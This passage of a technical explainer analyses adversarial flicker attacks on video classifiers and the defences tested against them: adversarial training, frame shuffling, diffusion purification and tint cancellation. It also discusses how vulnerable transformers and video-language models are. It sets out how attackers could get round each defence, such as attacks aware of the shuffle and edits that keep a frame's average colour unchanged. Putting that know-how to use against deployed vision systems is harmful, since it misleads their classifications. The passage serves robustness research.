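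A clip with a logit lead of 1 therefore needs an output change of at least 0.71, and a clip with a lead of 10 needs at least 7.1. If a universal flicker pattern moves the logits of most clips by similar amounts, the clips with narrow leads will flip first and the most confident ones may never flip. But a large output change isn't enough to flip the label, since it could raise the true class's logit or spread over classes that don't matter. The bound applies to the change in output rather than the tint, so a clip with a narrow lead could still keep its label if the model barely reacted to colour on that clip.

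Narrow leads may also explain the most striking result in Xie and colleagues' paper. They collected a million captioned pictures from the web and counted how often PMA left a model's original label unchanged. For the five leading ImageNet models, the share fell from above 59% on ImageNet's test images to below 19% on the web pictures. The web pictures weren't chosen to match ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the models must often have been choosing between several poor labels. Xie and colleagues don't report the leads, which would show whether this is the reason.

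Kalita and Singh tested the bound mainly with mild changes such as slight rotation, blur and JPEG compression. They measured how far these changes moved the logits on one set of images and used this to set a minimum lead for new images. Across 84 runs, the share of images that met the minimum and still flipped never exceeded the guaranteed rate. The guarantee requires the new images and changes to resemble the ones used to set the minimum, so it wouldn't cover an optimised tint.

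The same inequality applies to a label that an attacker has already changed. In the worked example, a margin of 0.05 leaves the wrong class only 0.12 ahead in logits, so a later change to the logits of size 0.085 could restore the correct label.

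## Defences, and whether newer video models resist flicker

A developer can defend a video classifier by retraining it or by altering each video before classifying it. Researchers have tested both approaches against flicker attacks, but apparently only with convolutional networks, which slide filters over the video.

### Training on attacked videos

Adversarial training, the defence behind the RobustBench image classifiers, solves two problems at once. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\sigma$ for a perturbation with size limit $\eta$, and CE for the cross-entropy loss on the correct label $y$. The developer looks for

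$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Bigl[\max_{\|\sigma\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \text{CE}\bigl(h_\theta(x+\sigma),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Adversarial training alternates between finding the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss (the inner maximum) and adjusting the parameters to reduce that loss (the outer minimum).

Kaleab Kinfu and René Vidal of Johns Hopkins University tested adversarial training on video in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*. They fine-tuned a 3D ResNeXt-101, a deep network whose filters span space and time, on UCF-101. It labelled 92.3% of clean test videos correctly, but only 2.4% when pixel noise could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

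Training on the strongest noise found within that limit raised accuracy under attack to 13.9% but cut clean accuracy to 28.8%. Training on weaker noise, which came from using too large a step size, gave higher accuracy both under attack (23.3%) and on clean video (64.1%).

They then trained on several types of attack together. Every few passes through the data, their adaptive method measures the model's loss under each attack and shifts training towards the attacks with the highest losses. The training attacks included noise confined to a patch, noise around the border of the frame, and two versions of an attack that perturbs the most influential frames first. They didn't include flicker, so the flicker results show whether training against other attacks also protects against flicker.

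The table gives accuracy on 100 UCF-101 videos. The "cleaning network" learns to turn attacked videos back into clean ones, which then go to an ordinary classifier. For the last row, Kinfu and Vidal trained the cleaning network and the classifier together.

| Defence | No attack | Influential frames (iterative) | Patch | Border | Flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
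| Video compression | 92.6% | 50.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 40.3% |
| Adaptive training | 92.6% | 74.9% | 67.5% | 80.2% | 53.1% |
| Cleaning network | 92.7% | 76.6% | 63.1% | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| Both, trained together | 79.3% | 86.3% | 81.9% | 86.6% | 58.1% |

Adaptive training recovered 70 to 86% of the accuracy lost to the attacks it trained on, but only 21% of the accuracy lost to flicker. With 100 videos, chance can easily move a figure by five points. The 11-point gain on flicker may be real, but the differences between the last three rows of the flicker column mean little.

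In principle, training on pixel noise could protect against faint flicker. Noise that can change every colour value by up to 8 steps includes every flicker pattern whose offsets stay within 8 steps, so a model that resisted all such noise would resist those patterns too. Universal patterns use offsets of up to 51 steps, far outside that limit. The obvious remedy is to train on flicker itself. Kinfu and Vidal list this as a candidate when they describe their method, but they don't report a model trained on flicker.

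Kinfu and Vidal's flicker attack was also fairly weak. It fooled the undefended network on about 55% of the videos the network had labelled correctly, whereas Pony and colleagues' single-video attack always fooled I3D. Kinfu and Vidal's formula averages the loss over several videos, as for a universal pattern, which might explain the difference. They attribute the loss to Carlini and Wagner, so their experiment tests the flicker attack but not necessarily the flicker loss.

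Compression didn't help against flicker at all, although it stopped the attack on influential frames in half of the videos. Flicker tints each frame uniformly, so it has no fine detail for compression to remove. But compression also did little against patch and border noise, so fine detail can't fully explain when compression works.

The jointly trained model in the last row of the table classifies 79.3% of clean videos correctly, but 82 to 87% of videos attacked with noise. An effective attack would lower accuracy, so this result is suspicious. Kinfu and Vidal note that the attacker in an earlier test targets only the classifier, not the cleaning network in front of it. An attacker with full access could compute gradients through both.

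Even if the results are taken at face value, joint training is a poor trade-off against flicker. It scores 13.4 points lower than the separate cleaning network on clean videos and 2.8 points higher on flickering ones, so it does better overall only if more than about 83% of incoming videos have been attacked.

### Shuffling the frames

*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a defence that needs no retraining. It builds a new video by repeatedly picking a random frame near the current position and copying a short run of frames from there. For I3D, each run is four frames long and starts up to three frames from the current position, so some frames appear twice and others are dropped. The model labels ten shuffled versions, and the defence combines the results.

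This works on clean videos because the models barely depend on frame order. When Hwang and colleagues replaced each video with a single frame repeated throughout, four networks still labelled 62 to 69% of the videos correctly.

They tested the defence on 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all four networks had labelled correctly, and compared it with randomized smoothing and denoised smoothing, two defences from image classification. The first adds random noise to the input, and the second also uses a network to remove noise. Every column of figures except the first shows accuracy under a flicker attack.

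| Model | Clean, shuffled | No defence | Randomized smoothing | Denoised smoothing | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 29.3% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 82.8% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 36.1% | 40.9% | 46.4% | 80.4% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 31.9% | 39.3% | 40.8% | 71.2% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 36.7% | 51.6% | 56.3% | 73.3% |

These results also suggest that most of this attack's effect depends on the order of the colours. Unlike in Pony and colleagues' shuffled copies, every frame here keeps its own tint and only the order changes. I3D still recovers 78% of the gap between its undefended accuracy and its accuracy on shuffled clean videos.

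The main reason probably isn't that the wrong label's lead was so narrow that any disturbance would have erased it. Randomized smoothing is also a disturbance, and with it I3D loses 22 points on clean videos and regains only 5.5 points under flicker.

Shuffling doesn't correct the colours that flicker changes. After shuffling, I3D's accuracy is 15 points lower on videos with flicker than on clean videos, compared with 4 points lower on videos with ordinary pixel noise.

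### When the attacker expects a shuffle

An attacker who knows about the shuffling can optimise a perturbation to work on average over many random shuffles. Hwang and colleagues tried such an attack, though they don't report a flicker version. Under this attack, I3D classified 97.6% of videos correctly, more than the 94.1% under pixel noise computed without accounting for the defence. Knowing about the defence shouldn't make an attack weaker, so this one was probably poorly optimised.

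Shuffling did much worse in later tests with pixel noise. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, tested it with two networks on two datasets. Accuracy was 74 to 86% under a standard attack that didn't account for the shuffling and 4 to 13% under one that did. An attack that averaged over random shuffles lowered accuracy to between 3 and 6%. For SlowFast on Kinetics, accuracy was 3.0%, whereas Hwang and colleagues had reported 94.8% against their own averaging attack.

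In *VCR-Bench*, a benchmark for video classifiers, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) also found that shuffling gave almost no benefit under a standard pixel attack. Average accuracy across their models was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% without it.

Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for flicker, but an attacker would have at least two options. They could train the pattern with random shuffles instead of the random shifts already used to make time-invariant patterns. They could also make the tint change more slowly, since swapping neighbouring frames has little effect when their tints are nearly the same, and no shuffle would alter a constant tint.

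In Hwang and colleagues' tests, noise patterns limited to 4 steps and repeated unchanged on every frame reduced I3D's accuracy to 17.9%. A constant tint has only three values to adjust, so it would presumably have to be much stronger to have the same effect.

### Rebuilding the video with a diffusion model

Purification is an attempt to remove a perturbation before classification. VideoPure does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic video. It partly converts the incoming video to noise and then reconstructs it, which is meant to remove the attacker's fine noise while preserving the action. The classifier labels several stages of the reconstruction, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

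Jiang and colleagues mention the flicker attack but didn't test it, and the result is hard to predict. A slightly tinted frame looks like a normal frame under different light, so the diffusion model might faithfully rebuild the tint. But VideoPure also penalises differences between neighbouring frames after allowing for motion, which might smooth out some of the flicker.

The results on pixel noise also warrant caution. On UCF-101, one network's accuracy was 96% on purified clean videos, 94.1% against an attacker who ignored the defence, and 100% against one who took it into account. The defence-aware attacker approximated the gradients by assuming that purification left the video unchanged. An attack with more accurate gradients was more effective in all four combinations of network and dataset, reducing accuracy to between 63% and 89%.

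A flicker attacker could avoid this gradient problem by testing one offset at a time, as in the score-based flicker attack sketched earlier. For a 32-frame pattern, each gradient estimate would require 97 runs of the whole system. Jiang and colleagues report 8.5 seconds per video, so each estimate would take about 14 minutes. Forty steps would take roughly nine hours, which is slow but feasible for one important video. The attacker would also need the probabilities behind each vote, not only the final label.

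### Cancelling the tint directly

A defence aimed specifically at flicker would remove colour changes that affect the whole frame. The simplest version subtracts each frame's average colour from all its pixels. If $x_t$ is a frame, $\bar{x}_t$ its average colour and $\delta_t$ the offset, then

$$(x_t + \delta_t) - (\bar{x}_t + \delta_t) = x_t - \bar{x}_t$$

The tint cancels exactly, however strong it is, unless some pixels have reached the top or bottom of their range. There seems to be no published test of this defence against flicker, and it has serious drawbacks.

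Average colour often carries real information. A mostly blue frame suggests a swimming pool, and a mostly white one a ski slope. When someone blows out candles in a dark room, the drop in brightness is part of the action. The developer could keep the clip's overall colour and remove only the changes from frame to frame, but this would let a constant tint through and would still remove the drop in brightness when the candles go out.

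Subtracting each frame's average can add flicker to a clean video. Suppose a white van (pixel value 200) drives in front of a grey wall (pixel value 100) until it fills half the picture. The average rises from 100 to 150, so the defence darkens the visible part of the wall by 50 steps, although the wall hasn't changed. The classifier would need retraining on videos processed this way.

An attacker who knows about the subtraction could brighten the left half of each frame and darken the right half by the same amount, which leaves the average unchanged. This would no longer be a flicker pattern, but almost as simple. A real lamp produces uneven changes anyway. When the lamp in the earlier example becomes 20% brighter, the white wall gains 17 steps, the grey shirt 9 and the dark trousers 2. If they fill equal areas, subtracting the average leaves the wall about 8 steps too bright and the trousers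 about 7 too dark.

### Transformers and video-language models

The networks in the published flicker tests date from roughly 2017 to 2021. Many newer classifiers are transformers, which compare patches of a video with one another instead of sliding filters over it. Video-language models answer questions about a video in words. No published test seems to have measured how vulnerable either kind is to flicker.

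VCR-Bench could be used to measure whether newer video models resist flicker. It covers 30 classifiers, including transformers and models trained on both video and text, and it accepts new attacks, but flicker isn't among its current 14. In a test on 100 Kinetics videos, Plinskiy and colleagues found that attacks succeeded on 76.9% of videos for R(2+1)D, one of the models originally attacked with flicker. The rate was 66.0% for VideoMAEv2, a recent transformer, and 49.5% for TAdaFormer, the most resistant model. But TSN and TSM, two older convolutional designs, were also more resistant than most of the transformers, at 58.4% and 54.9%. Newer models are therefore not reliably harder to attack, at least with the methods in this benchmark.

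*ReToMe-VA* (2024) provides the closest evidence on colour. It compares several attacks that were made on one convolutional network and then tests them on other models. ReColorAdv, a recolouring attack, fooled the original network every time but fooled four transformers only 5 to 13% of the time. Another, ColorFool, fooled the original network only 31.8% of the time but fooled the transformer TimeSformer almost as often, at 30.8%, so colour changes can mislead a transformer. Neither attack is a flicker pattern, and an attacker with access to the transformer's own gradients might do far better.

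For models that combine vision and language, the closest tests use still images. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) reports that optimised lighting lowered the score of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, from 78.6 to 63.7. A random version of the same attack lowered it to 69.0, which is almost two-thirds of that drop. For OpenFlamingo, a similar model, the random version caused less than a quarter of the drop. A flicker test on these models would need to use video and include a random baseline.

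How a model samples frames could affect its resistance to flicker as much as its architecture does. Video-language models often process only a few of a video's frames. A model that takes one frame per second from a 25-frame-per-second video misses 24 of every 25 colour offsets. An attacker who edits the file can concentrate on the sampled frames if they know which ones the model will use, but an attacker with a lamp usually can't know. The model would then receive an unpredictable selection of the pattern's colours, and any effect that depends on rapid changes between neighbouring frames would probably be lost.

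The flicker loss would also need to be adapted for models that write free text, because they have no fixed list of classes. If the question offers a few possible answers, the attacker can treat each answer as a class and use its probability. An open question can be answered correctly in many different wordings, so lowering the probability of one may only make the model produce another with the same meaning.
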